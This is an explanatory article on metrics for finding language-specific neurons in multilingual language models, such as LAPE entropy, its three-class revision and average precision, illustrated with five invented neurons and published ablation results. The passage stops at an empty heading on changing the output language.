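# Metrics for detecting language-specific neurons in large language models

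## Neurons, languages and what "specific" can mean

A multilingual language model reads and writes dozens of languages with a single set of parameters. It contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, some of which respond mostly to one language. Researchers have proposed several metrics for finding these, and a language-specific neuron is one that such a metric, with given thresholds, assigns to one language or a few. These neurons are relevant to how one model keeps many languages apart, and changing their activity can change the language the model writes in. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) identified about 23,000 of them among the 2.29 million neurons in the largest version of LLaMA-2, Meta's openly released model. When they raised the activity of the neurons for Indonesian, the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered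 in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%.

The metrics do not all measure the same property, though, and some use values from different points in a neuron's computation. Knowing what a neuron computes makes both differences easier to understand.

### The feed-forward block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to each token's vector. The neurons discussed here are the hidden units of the feed-forward block.

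In its plain form, as Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes it without constant terms, the block is

FFN(x) = f(x W₁) W₂

where x is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and f is an activation function that acts on each number separately. The classic choice for f is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Neuron j owns one column of W₁ and one row of W₂. The column and x together give a single number, f turns that number into the neuron's activation aⱼ, and the activation scales the row, which is the neuron's output vector vⱼ. The whole block is therefore a weighted sum:

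FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) bases its account of the block on this sum. A neuron contributes almost nothing to the sum if its output vector is near zero, even when its activation is large. The sum also has many terms, so removing one neuron will seldom change it much. In the paper's 16-layer model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it.

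Most recent models use a gated block, which has a third matrix:

FFN(x) = ( f(x W_gate) ⊗ x W_up ) W_down

The sign ⊗ means multiplication number by number. Shazeer tried several versions with different functions f, cutting the number of hidden units by a third to keep the parameter count level. Most of them predicted missing text better than the plain block. He had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". In the version called SwiGLU, f is SiLU (also called Swish), defined as SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all use SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

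A gated neuron thus has two input vectors and one output vector, and there are two places to read it:

- The **gate activation** is a = f(w_gate · x), the output of the activation function before anything multiplies it.
- The **gate-up product** is z = a × (w_up · x), the number that scales the output vector and so reaches the rest of the model.

The gate activation and its product with the up projection can differ in sign. Suppose the gate input is 2 and the up projection gives −1.5. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the product is about −2.64. The gate is open, but the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector. Now let the gate input be −1 with the same up projection. SiLU is slightly below zero for negative inputs, so the gate activation is about −0.27 and the product is about +0.40. The usual convention counts this neuron as off, but it still adds about 0.40 times its output vector. Gerstner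 and Schütze (2025) point out both effects in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* and warn against treating SiLU as if it were ReLU.

Tang and colleagues read the gate activation and call a neuron activated when that value exceeds zero. This value is useful because its sign carries information. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, over seven languages, the gate activation is positive about 25% of the time, with wide variation between layers, while the gate-up product is positive about half the time in every layer. Counting how often the product is positive therefore reveals little, but the product is what the neuron passes on. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, read the product and average its absolute value, so its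 sign does not matter. The choice between gate activation and product also affects which neurons a metric finds.

Studies also differ in what they count as a neuron. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, one per hidden unit. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,359,872 in the same model, which matches the total number of outputs from all its weight matrices, including those in attention. A claim that "1% of neurons" are specific to some language therefore means different things under the two counts.

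### Three meanings of "specific to French"

One meaning is **selectivity**, where a neuron activates often or strongly on French tokens and rarely or weakly on others. Tang and colleagues measure this with language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They take the share of tokens in each language on which the neuron's gate activation is positive, then score how evenly those shares are spread across the languages. Low entropy means that one or two languages account for most of the activity. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same score but calls the resulting neurons "language-associated", a more cautious label that fits the measurement better. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the full range of a neuron's activation values in each language and looks for languages whose values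 overlap little with the rest. This is a broader sense of selectivity, because French can stand apart when the neuron's values are lower on French than on other languages, as well as when they are higher.

**Decodability** means that a neuron's activation alone is enough to tell whether a text is French. Kojima and colleagues average a neuron's output over a text and use the result as a score for whether the text is in the target language. They evaluate that score by average precision, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks correct cases above incorrect ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trains sparse probes, which are linear classifiers restricted to a small number k of neurons. French can be decoded just as well from a neuron that is inactive on French and active on other text, which is why Kojima and colleagues keep the 1,000 neurons with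 the lowest average precision as well as the 1,000 with the highest.

The strictest reading of "specific" is **necessity**, which means that removing a neuron harms the model's performance in French more than in other languages. Without this comparison, any neuron the whole model depends on would count as French. Armstrong and colleagues therefore set aside the most active 0.1% of neurons, because removing them harms everything. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) argue that necessity should define language specificity. They trace the model's predictions back to individual neurons to find candidates, then switch the candidates off to see which language gets worse. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a more local version called Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND), which measures how much a layer's output changes when one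 neuron is deactivated. PLND scores each language separately, so a neuron with a high score for French may score equally high for English.

| Metric | What it computes | Meaning of "specific" |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of activation probabilities (LAPE) | How unevenly a neuron's activity spreads over languages | Selectivity |
| Overlap between activation distributions | How far the neuron's values in some languages stand apart from the rest | Selectivity, broadly understood |
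| Average precision | How well the neuron's value ranks French texts above others | Decodability |
| Sparse probe | How well k neurons together classify the language | Decodability |
| PLND | How much the layer's output changes without the neuron | Necessity, within one layer |
| Relevance attribution (CRANE) | How much of the model's prediction traces back to the neuron | Necessity, estimated and then tested |

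These properties often occur together, but there is evidence from real models that one can occur without the others. Armstrong and colleagues looked at four academic subject areas, such as biomedicine and quantitative reasoning, in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A linear classifier could identify the subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time. Yet none of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity on one subject, and switching off the 2% most selective for a subject hurt performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. When the same procedure was applied to English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, around 1% of neurons exceeded the 60% threshold, and switching off one language's neurons harmed almost only that language. So languages do seem to have neurons of their own in a way that academic subjects do not. But the subject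 result is a warning about method, because a classifier can succeed using information spread thinly over many neurons, none of which matters much.

A neuron can be active almost only on one language and still have little effect on how well the model predicts that language. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active almost only on French text. Fixing one such neuron at zero in a model of 70 million parameters raised the prediction error on French by 8% on average. In a model of 6.9 billion parameters, the rise was 0.2%. The most likely reason is redundancy, since the larger model has about forty times as many neurons that can contribute to predicting French.

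Selectivity and necessity are harder to distinguish because the results conflict. When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons that LAPE assigned to a language, the model's predictions got worse mainly in that language. But when Le and Li did the same for Vietnamese in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test went from 37% to 38%. The results may both be right, since the first study measured how well the model predicts running text and the second measured how well it answers questions.

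### Comparing sets and altering neurons

The usual measure of agreement between the sets of neurons found by two metrics, or for two languages, is the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Two sets of 1,000 neurons that share 250 have an index of 250 / 1,750, or about 0.14, even though they share a quarter of their neurons.

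To test whether a neuron is necessary, researchers commonly take it out in one of two ways. Zero-ablation sets its activation to zero while the model runs. Mean-patching replaces the activation with the neuron's average over the other languages, so a French neuron is about as active on French text as it would be on English or Chinese.

Zero-ablation is simpler, but zero is not a neutral value for every neuron. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call replacement by an average slightly more principled. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero-ablation in its main experiments but acknowledges that zero is arbitrary. The two interventions can lead to quite different conclusions about the same neurons.

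### Five invented neurons

A small example with invented numbers lets us compare the metrics on equal terms. It has four languages and five neurons, A to E. Each percentage is the share of tokens on which a neuron's gate activation is positive.

| Neuron | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Further facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 5% | 5% | Ordinary output weights |
| B | 0.05% | 2% | 0.05% | 0.05% | Almost always off |
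| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Value near 3 on French, near 1 elsewhere |
| D | 5% | 80% | 5% | 5% | Output weights near zero |
| E | 5% | 5% | 70% | 70% | Shared by two languages |

Neuron A fits most people's idea of a "French neuron". Its activation is positive 16 times as often on French as on anything else, and because its output weights are ordinary, removing it could affect the model's output.

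B has an even more lopsided ratio, 40 to 1, but it is inactive on 98% of French tokens. Such a neuron might respond to one French word or construction rather than to French in general. Gurnee and colleagues describe this pattern in terms of classification: a neuron that is nearly always right when active, but misses most cases, probably represents something narrower than the category under study.

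C's activation is positive 100% of the time in every language, so counting positive activations can't show which language it is specific to. Only the size of the activation differs between languages. Some real neurons behave this way, and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* lists the pattern as one of four typical ones among the neurons it finds. The type of intervention also matters for C. On French text, mean-patching changes its activation from 3 to 1, which is a normal value for C in the other three languages, while zero-ablation changes it to 0, which C never reaches in any language.

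D has exactly the same activations as A, so any metric based only on activations must give them the same score. But D's output vector is close to zero, so its activation barely affects the rest of the model. Distinguishing A from D requires a metric that accounts for what happens after the neuron activates.

E is specific to a pair of languages, Chinese and Japanese. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of their Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, and they suggest this is because the two scripts share characters. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* places 57.6% of the neurons it links to Chinese in a joint Chinese–Japanese group. Whether E counts as language-specific depends on whether the metric allows for groups and on which languages the researcher includes. Without the Japanese column, E would look nearly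 as specific to Chinese as A is to French.

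## Entropy of activation probabilities

Neuron A in the example appears specific to French because French accounts for most of its activity, and LAPE measures this concentration. LAPE is still a common point of comparison. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a paper on steering a model towards a chosen language, uses it as a baseline, and several newer metrics began as attempts to fix its shortcomings.

### Computing the score

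LAPE needs a model and a body of text in each of several languages, but no training. The procedure of Tang and colleagues comes down to six steps:

1. Run the model over the texts in each language k. For every neuron, count the tokens on which the gate activation is above zero and divide by the number of tokens. This gives the activation probability pₖ.
2. Scale each neuron's probabilities so that they sum to one over the languages: qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … ).
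3. Take the entropy of these shares: LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … ).
4. Discard every neuron whose activation probability stays below a floor in all languages. The floor is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, pooled over neurons and languages.
5. Keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons in the model.
6. Assign each of these to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the floor.

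For neuron A, the percentages 5, 80, 5 and 5 add up to 95. Dividing by 95 gives French a share of 0.842 and each of the other languages 0.053. French contributes about 0.145 to the entropy and each of the others about 0.155, for a total of 0.61 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The lowest score is 0, for a neuron active in only one language. The highest is the logarithm of the number of languages, which is 1.39 for four languages and 1.95 for the seven that Tang and colleagues used. Raising e to the power of the score gives an effective number of languages, which is about 1.8 for A and 4 for a neuron equally active in all four languages.

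The floor in step 4 is needed because the scaling in step 2 removes the overall level of activity and leaves only the proportions. A neuron that is positive on 0.8% of French tokens and 0.05% of all others has the same shares as A, and therefore the same score of 0.61, although A is active a hundred times as often. A neuron that is positive on one French token in 100 million and on nothing else has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, so a ranking by entropy alone would put such accidental cases at the top.

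In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 the floor came to 0.515, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. Applied to the five invented neurons, that value gives the following results:

| Neuron | LAPE (nats) | Highest activation probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 80% | French |
| B | 0.33 | 2% | Removed by the floor |
| C | 1.39 | 100% | Missed, because its activity is perfectly even |
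| D | 0.61 | 80% | French |
| E | 0.94 | 70% | Chinese and Japanese, if 0.94 is low enough |

B has the lowest entropy of the five, and only the floor excludes it. The results for C and D are as expected, since the score uses neither the size of an activation nor the output weights. The result for E depends on the other neurons in the model. Step 5 selects a fixed 1%, so E's score of 0.94 qualifies only if few other neurons score lower.

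A floor this high excludes some neurons that identify a language well. A neuron active on 40% of French tokens and 0.1% of all others separates French from the rest far more sharply than A does, but it is excluded because 0.40 is below 0.515. Entropy also treats activity and silence differently. If a neuron is active on 80% of tokens in English, Chinese and Japanese but only 5% in French, its silence is good evidence that a text is French. Because its activity is spread over three languages, however, it scores 1.18 and looks almost as general as C.

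The order of steps 4 and 5 also matters. If the 1% cut came first, the floor would then remove many of the selected neurons, such as B, and leave far fewer than 1%. Tang and colleagues describe the floor as a refinement of the 1% selection, but they end up with about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons, a full 1%, which is consistent with applying the floor first. The developer tvkain applies the floor first in *lsn-analysis / identify.py*, public code that compares English with Basque. The code gives every neuron below the floor an infinite entropy, so those neurons can't be among the lowest.

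The score also depends on what counts as "active", as *Neural FOXP2* points out. Tang and colleagues' rule works well on the gate activation but badly on the gate-up product, whose sign barely varies with the language. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selected neurons by the product in Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages fell from 22.8 to 4.5.

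Because of the quota, the procedure selects 1% of the neurons in any model, even one with no neurons that specialise in languages. A low score therefore only makes a neuron a candidate, and showing that the candidates matter requires changing them and observing the effect on the model.

### The original experiments

Tang and colleagues applied LAPE to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and to the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, an open model trained on a more balanced mix of languages. They used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, to exclude other influences. They tested English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, but omitted Japanese for BLOOM, which was not trained on it. They estimated activation probabilities from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. The published version of the paper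 also covers Mistral, another open model.

In the main test, the researchers zero-ablated one language's neurons and measured the change in perplexity for every language. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a rise means worse prediction. A value of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The test texts were a million tokens per language from Wikipedia, all written after September 2022 so that neither model had seen them in training.

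On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they compared LAPE with three alternatives, each selecting 1% of the neurons or parameters:

- **Mean-activation entropy** replaces each activation probability with the neuron's average activation in that language, then takes the entropy in the same way.
- **Parameter change** starts from separate copies of the model, each fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions in one language. It selects parameters that changed little for one or two languages and a lot for the others, including parameters in the attention modules.
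- **Random choice** picks neurons for each language without looking at them.

Switching off the neurons that LAPE selected for a language raised perplexity mainly in that language. Switching off those selected by mean-activation entropy caused more interference between languages. For instance, switching off the neurons it selected for Indonesian also raised perplexity in Spanish. Neurons selected by parameter change or at random showed no clear pattern by language.

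Mean-activation entropy is the most informative comparison because it applies the same formula to different inputs. In principle, averages should help with neurons like C. If C averages 3 on French and 1 on each of the other languages, its entropy falls slightly, as it should, from 1.39 to 1.24. But a few very large values can dominate an average, and SiLU allows negative averages, which can't be converted into sensible shares. Counting positive tokens avoids both problems but misses C's stronger activation on French. The entropy is still needed because ranking neurons by activation probability alone would put C, which is always active, at the top for all four languages.

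The comparison with parameter change is weaker evidence for LAPE because that method zeroes 1% of individual weights, including some in attention, while LAPE silences 1% of feed-forward neurons. A poor result for parameter change could come from the type of intervention as much as from the choice of weights.

The pattern across languages also held in the larger LLaMA-2 models and in BLOOM. Tang and colleagues observed that neurons in larger models are more often specific to a single language. Turning off the neurons for either Chinese or Japanese still harmed performance in the other, as expected from the overlap between the two sets.

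### Effects on written answers

Perplexity measures prediction one token at a time. To test the effect on whole answers, Tang and colleagues translated a set of open-ended questions into six languages, had the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 answer them, and asked GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 10. They then repeated this with one language's neurons switched off at a time. The table lists these grades with the number of neurons that LAPE found for each language and the language's share of LLaMA-2's training text. The last column gives the average grade over the five runs in which another language's neurons were off.

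| Language | Share of training text | Neurons | Grade, intact model | Grade without own neurons | Grade without another language's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 836 | – | – | – |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 5,153 | 4.30 | 2.46 | 3.60 |
| French | 0.16% | 6,082 | 4.19 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 6,154 | 3.51 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 4,980 | 3.70 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
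| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6,106 | 4.16 | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 5,216 | 2.86 | 1.84 | 2.63 |

Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were disabled, with an average drop of 1.39 points. One answer to a question in Simplified Chinese mixed Traditional characters with English phrases.

The separation between languages is much less clean here than the perplexity results suggest. Switching off another language's neurons still lowered grades by 0.63 points on average, so the selectivity ratio, on-target damage divided by off-target damage, is only 2.2. French and Spanish are the extreme case. French answers lost 1.69 points without the French neurons and 1.62 without the Spanish ones, so by this measure the Spanish neurons matter almost as much to French as its own do. The grades also have limited room to fall because they start between 2.86 and 4.30, as a base model with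 so little non-English training answers questions poorly.

Tang and colleagues also raised the same neurons to their average activation for the corresponding language. The model then answered in the right language more often in all six cases. The quality grades rose in five and fell in Vietnamese, from 3.70 to 3.57. They could also make the model answer a Spanish question in Chinese by turning off the Spanish neurons and raising the Chinese ones.

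### How many neurons, and where

The per-language counts add up to 34,527, more than the total of about 23,000 neurons, because step 6 can assign a neuron to more than one language. On average, each neuron is assigned to 1.5 languages.

English has only 836 neurons, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The count could also be low because entropy only finds neurons that English does not share with other languages. In a model trained on 90% English text, most of the neurons that process English may well be active on other languages too, which would give them a high entropy. Some neurons might also mark English by their negative values, which a count of positive activations would miss.

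English makes up only a third of BLOOM's training text, but it again has the fewest neurons, with 445. Indonesian has the most neurons, with 2,823, and the smallest share of training text among the six languages, at 1.39%. Rarer languages do not always have more neurons, however, since Vietnamese has a share of 3.04% and only 551 neurons.

The neurons are also unevenly distributed across layers. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the second of 80 layers has nearly 7,000 assignments, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues compared these counts with how similarly each layer represents the same question in different languages. Similarity is low in the first and last layers and high in the middle, the reverse of the neuron counts. They infer that the first layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last layers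 convert that representation back into words.

BLOOM fits only half of this account. Just 27 of its roughly 6,070 assignments are in the lower half of the model, and none are in the first four layers. Both model families have language-specific neurons at the top, but the cluster at the bottom may be specific to LLaMA-2. Either BLOOM converts languages into a shared form without language-specific neurons, or its early neurons do this in a way that LAPE doesn't detect.

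### A revised score with three classes

LAPE sorts neurons into two groups, language-specific and all others. Neuron E fits neither group well because it serves two languages. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs’ Multilingual Capabilities?* that many neurons are like this, active on several languages but not all, and that sorting into only two groups hides them. They changed both the score and the sorting method.

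The revised score subtracts a multiple of the neuron's highest activation probability:

score = LAPE − λ × max(pₖ)

A low score is still good, so the new term favours neurons that are strongly active in at least one language. The weight λ sets how much this activity counts relative to concentration. If λ is too large, neurons that are always active get the best scores. With λ at 4, for example, C would rank ahead of A. Zhang and colleagues therefore set λ automatically, at a value that excludes neurons active in all languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* followed their procedure for three models and obtained λ values between 0.297 and 0.441.

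With the Llama-3.1-8B value of 0.341, for example, the scores become 0.34 for A and D, 0.32 for B, 1.05 for C and 0.70 for E. B still ranks slightly ahead of A. The new term narrows the gap between them from 0.28 to about 0.01, but the method needs a floor as much as the original did.

Zhang and colleagues also use that floor to classify neurons. They take the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores, as before, and count the languages in which each one's activation probability is among the top 5% of all such probabilities. A neuron that passes in exactly one language is **language-specific**, one that passes in several but not all is **language-related**, and one that passes in every language is **general**. With the floor at 0.515, A and D are specific to French, E is related to Chinese and Japanese, and C is general. B passes in no language, so it has no class. E now has a suitable label,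 but C is still misclassified because the count again ignores how strongly it activates.

Zhang and colleagues tested the classes on two 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned for mathematics, mainly one called MistralMathOctopus, in ten languages. They computed the activation probabilities on answers to mathematics problems instead of Wikipedia text. Then they switched neurons off and measured accuracy on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems per language. The intact model solved 57.8% on average. The table gives the average loss of accuracy over the ten languages, in percentage points:

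| Neurons switched off | Loss in the same language | Loss in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Language-specific | 4 | 0 |
| Specific and related | 26 | 3 |
| Specific, related and general | 37 | 19 |

Switching off only the language-specific neurons had little effect on most languages. Thai lost 22 points and Bengali 9, but no other language lost more than 6, and with 250 problems one point is only two or three answers. When the language-related neurons were switched off as well, Japanese lost 53 points, Thai 52 and Russian 42, which left Thai and Japanese close to zero. In this model, a language therefore depends mostly on neurons it shares with some other languages, which a strict one-language definition leaves out.

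Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing one language's related neurons has no significant effect on other languages, whose scores fell by an average of 3 points. Some languages lost far more. Removing the Bengali neurons lowered Thai by 40 points, more than the 36 Bengali itself lost, and Japanese by 32. Removing the Japanese neurons lowered Thai by 29 and Chinese by 23. Removing the neurons for French, German or Spanish hardly affected the other two. The shared neurons seem to be concentrated among the Asian languages in the set, and those identified as related to Bengali may simply be related to several languages in non-Latin scripts.

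MGSM answers counted only if they were correct and in the right language, so a model that solved a Thai problem correctly in English would fail. The large losses in accuracy could therefore reflect a change of output language, a loss of mathematical ability, or both.

English is again an exception, with 46 language-specific and 603 language-related neurons, against averages of 613 and 2,006 for the other nine languages. Removing both sets lowered English accuracy by one point. Zhang and colleagues argue that English serves as a pivot for the other languages, so the neurons it relies on are active for nearly all of them and are classed as general. English lost 12 points when the general neurons were also off, which offers some support for this explanation. But that was the smallest loss of any language in its own test, so the general neurons don't account for much of the model's English ability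 either. Swahili shows a similar pattern even though it is not a dominant language, losing 2 points without its specific and related neurons and 33 when the general ones were also off.

Zhang and colleagues used the three classes to study what changes inside a model when further training rewards it for answering in other languages as it would in English. After this training, the number of neurons active in only one language fell by 486, and the number active in two fell by 236. Every group active in three or more languages grew, and the number active in all ten rose by 971. This shift towards shared neurons would be hard to see with only two categories.

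The revision also appears to be better at finding neurons specific to a single language. In a later comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, intervening on the language-specific neurons it identified did less damage to other languages, relative to the damage to the target language, than intervening on those identified by the original LAPE.

### A score relative to its languages

In both versions, the score depends on which languages are included, a limitation that Tang and colleagues state. With only one language, step 2 would give every neuron a share of 1 and an entropy of zero, so no absolute threshold could show whether a neuron is tied to that language.

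Any set of languages has the same problem in a milder form. If Japanese is missing from the example, the entropy of neuron E drops from 0.94 to 0.46, close to neuron A's 0.43 over the same three languages. The label "specific to Chinese" therefore means "specific to Chinese among these languages", and the seven languages in the original study are a small sample of those that a current model can write. Experiments are needed to show how much the results change with the language set, the floor and the 1% cut-off.

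## Average precision as a language classifier score

Average precision (AP) treats a single neuron as a classifier and measures how well its activation value distinguishes texts in one language from texts in others. Because AP uses activation strength, it gives a high score to neuron C, which is always active but about three times as strongly on French. LAPE misses this neuron because it only counts how often a neuron is active in each language.

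### From concepts to languages

Researchers used AP to score neurons for concepts before anyone used it for languages. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) used it to find "expert units", neurons whose activation indicates whether a text contains a given concept. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) used such units to steer GPT-2. They defined each concept by 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and 100 to 1,000 that did not. To compute a unit's AP, they ranked these sentences by the unit's highest value on any token. They then fixed the units with the highest AP at their average value for sentences with the concept. With 60 units fixed for "bird", GPT-2 continued "Once upon a time" with text about an invasion of house sparrows. When they fixed 200 units, the text broke down into repetitions of the word "bird".

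Kojima and colleagues adapted this method to languages. For each target language, it has four steps:

1. Label every text 1 if it is in the target language and 0 if it is in any other.
2. Run the model on each text and average each neuron's output over the tokens.
3. Rank the texts by this average, from highest to lowest, and compute the neuron's AP.
4. Keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest AP and the 1,000 with the lowest.

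Step 2 replaces the maximum with the average because the aim was to find neurons that respond consistently throughout a text. Neuron A, for example, is active on 5% of English tokens, so it is active at least once in about 87% of 40-token English sentences, and the maximum would hardly separate English sentences from French ones. The average separates them easily, since the neuron is active on about 32 tokens in a French sentence of that length and about two in an English one.

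Step 4 is also new, because Suau and colleagues kept only the top of the list. Kojima and colleagues left out the input and output layers, whose units belong to particular words or characters. In the remaining layers, they counted a wider set of units as neurons than Tang and colleagues did.

### Computing average precision

Precision is the share of target texts among all the texts down to some point in the ranking. AP is the average of the precision values at each target text:

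AP = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + n/rₙ) / n

where n is the number of target texts and rᵢ is the rank of the i-th one. Suppose that two of six texts are in French, and a neuron ranks them first and third. The precision is 1/1 at the first French text and 2/3 at the second, so AP is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the neuron ranked both French texts on top, AP would be 1.

The worst possible order puts the French texts fifth and sixth, which still gives an average precision of (1/5 + 2/6) / 2 = 0.27. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) derive this minimum for any number of texts in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*. Kojima and colleagues used 500 texts in the target language and 2,500 in five other languages, which gives a minimum of about 0.09. A random order gives about 0.17, the share of target texts in the collection.

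The scale is therefore lopsided. Scores above chance span a range of 0.83, while those below chance span only 0.08. A neuron whose values are always highest on French and one whose values are always lowest on French both classify the language without error, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.09, only slightly below chance. Kojima and colleagues avoid comparing the two kinds by taking 1,000 neurons from each end of the scale. However, their procedure doesn't check whether the last neuron selected from one end classifies as well as the last from the other.

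One simple remedy is to reverse the sign of a neuron's values and recompute AP, which would put neurons that rank target texts high and those that rank them low on the same scale. Another is to use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random target text ranks above a random other text. AUROC is 0.5 by chance, 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a perfectly inverted one. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) ranks language neurons by AUROC but keeps only the highest-scoring ones, so it does not use AUROC's symmetry around 0.5. Boyd and colleagues propose subtracting the minimum possible AP and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. This makes scores easier to compare across collections with different shares of target texts, but the chance level would still be about 0.09 in this case, far from the midpoint of 0.5.

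### The five neurons again

The invented example has four languages, so with equal numbers of texts in each, the average precision expected by chance is 0.25 and the lowest possible is about 0.14. The scores below assume that, within a language, a neuron's values vary little except for whether it is on or off.

| Neuron | Target language | AP | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Near 1 | Far more active tokens in every French text |
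| B | French | 0.4 to 0.98 | Depends on the length of the texts |
| C | French | Near 1 | Always active, but more strongly on French |
| D | French | Near 1 | Same activations as A |
| E | Chinese | About 0.5 | Japanese texts rank equally high |
| E | French | About 0.15 | English texts rank equally low |

B is active on only 2% of French tokens, so many short French texts contain no active token and look the same as English ones. Its AP is about 0.4 for texts of 10 tokens, 0.7 for 40 and 0.98 for 200. AP has no equivalent of LAPE's activity floor, and a neuron that responds to one common French word can score almost as high as A if the texts are long enough. D scores as high as A because AP, like LAPE, ignores the output weights.

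E shows another effect of the lopsided scale. Being high on a second language halves a neuron's score, since E gets 0.5 for Chinese and a purely Chinese neuron would get 1. But being low on a second language hardly changes the score. E gets 0.15 for French, and a neuron low on French alone would get 0.14. The list of the lowest French neurons could therefore include many that are equally low on some other language.

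The bottom list finds neurons that LAPE overlooks. If a neuron is mostly silent on French but active on the other three languages, its high entropy makes it look general, but it has the lowest possible AP for French. The same applies to neurons that mark a language with negative values, as some English neurons do in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*.

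Average precision (AP) fails when a neuron's activation on the target language lies between its activations on other languages. If a neuron averages 1 on English, 2 on French and 3 on Chinese and Japanese, a lower and an upper cut-off would together identify French perfectly. But AP depends only on how the texts rank by activation, and the Chinese and Japanese texts rank above the French ones, so the AP for French is 0.19, close to chance.

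### Location and overlap

Kojima and colleagues applied the method to English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese in eight models: three versions of Meta's multilingual model XGLM, three versions of BLOOM, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They used 500 texts per language, half from PAWS-X, a collection of paraphrases, and half from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark. The printed samples are mostly single sentences, so this is far less text than the 100 million tokens per language that Tang and colleagues used for LAPE.

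Neurons at both ends of the ranking were mostly in the first and last few layers, while those near the median were mostly in the middle layers. The curves that Kojima and colleagues fitted to the layer counts show exceptions to this pattern, although their paper describes it as the same across languages and models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the highest-scoring neurons for Chinese and Japanese cluster at both ends of the model, whereas those for French and Spanish cluster only towards the output. This may be because French and Spanish resemble English, LLaMA-2's dominant language, and so need less conversion in the early layers.

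The sets for different languages overlapped little. In the smallest XGLM, with 564 million parameters, each pair of languages shared between 21 and 93 of their 2,000 neurons, or less than 5%. The overlap exceeded 5% in some other models. For example, Spanish and French shared 168 neurons (8.4%) in the 560-million-parameter BLOOM and 140 (7%) in the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

The overlap is low partly because no neuron can have an AP near 1 for two languages at once. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons from the smallest XGLM would share about 18, so the observed overlaps range from roughly chance level to five times that. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, French and Spanish share only 34 neurons, but random sets would share about three. Related languages can therefore share many more neurons than expected by chance, even when the percentage looks negligible.

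### Changing the language of the output

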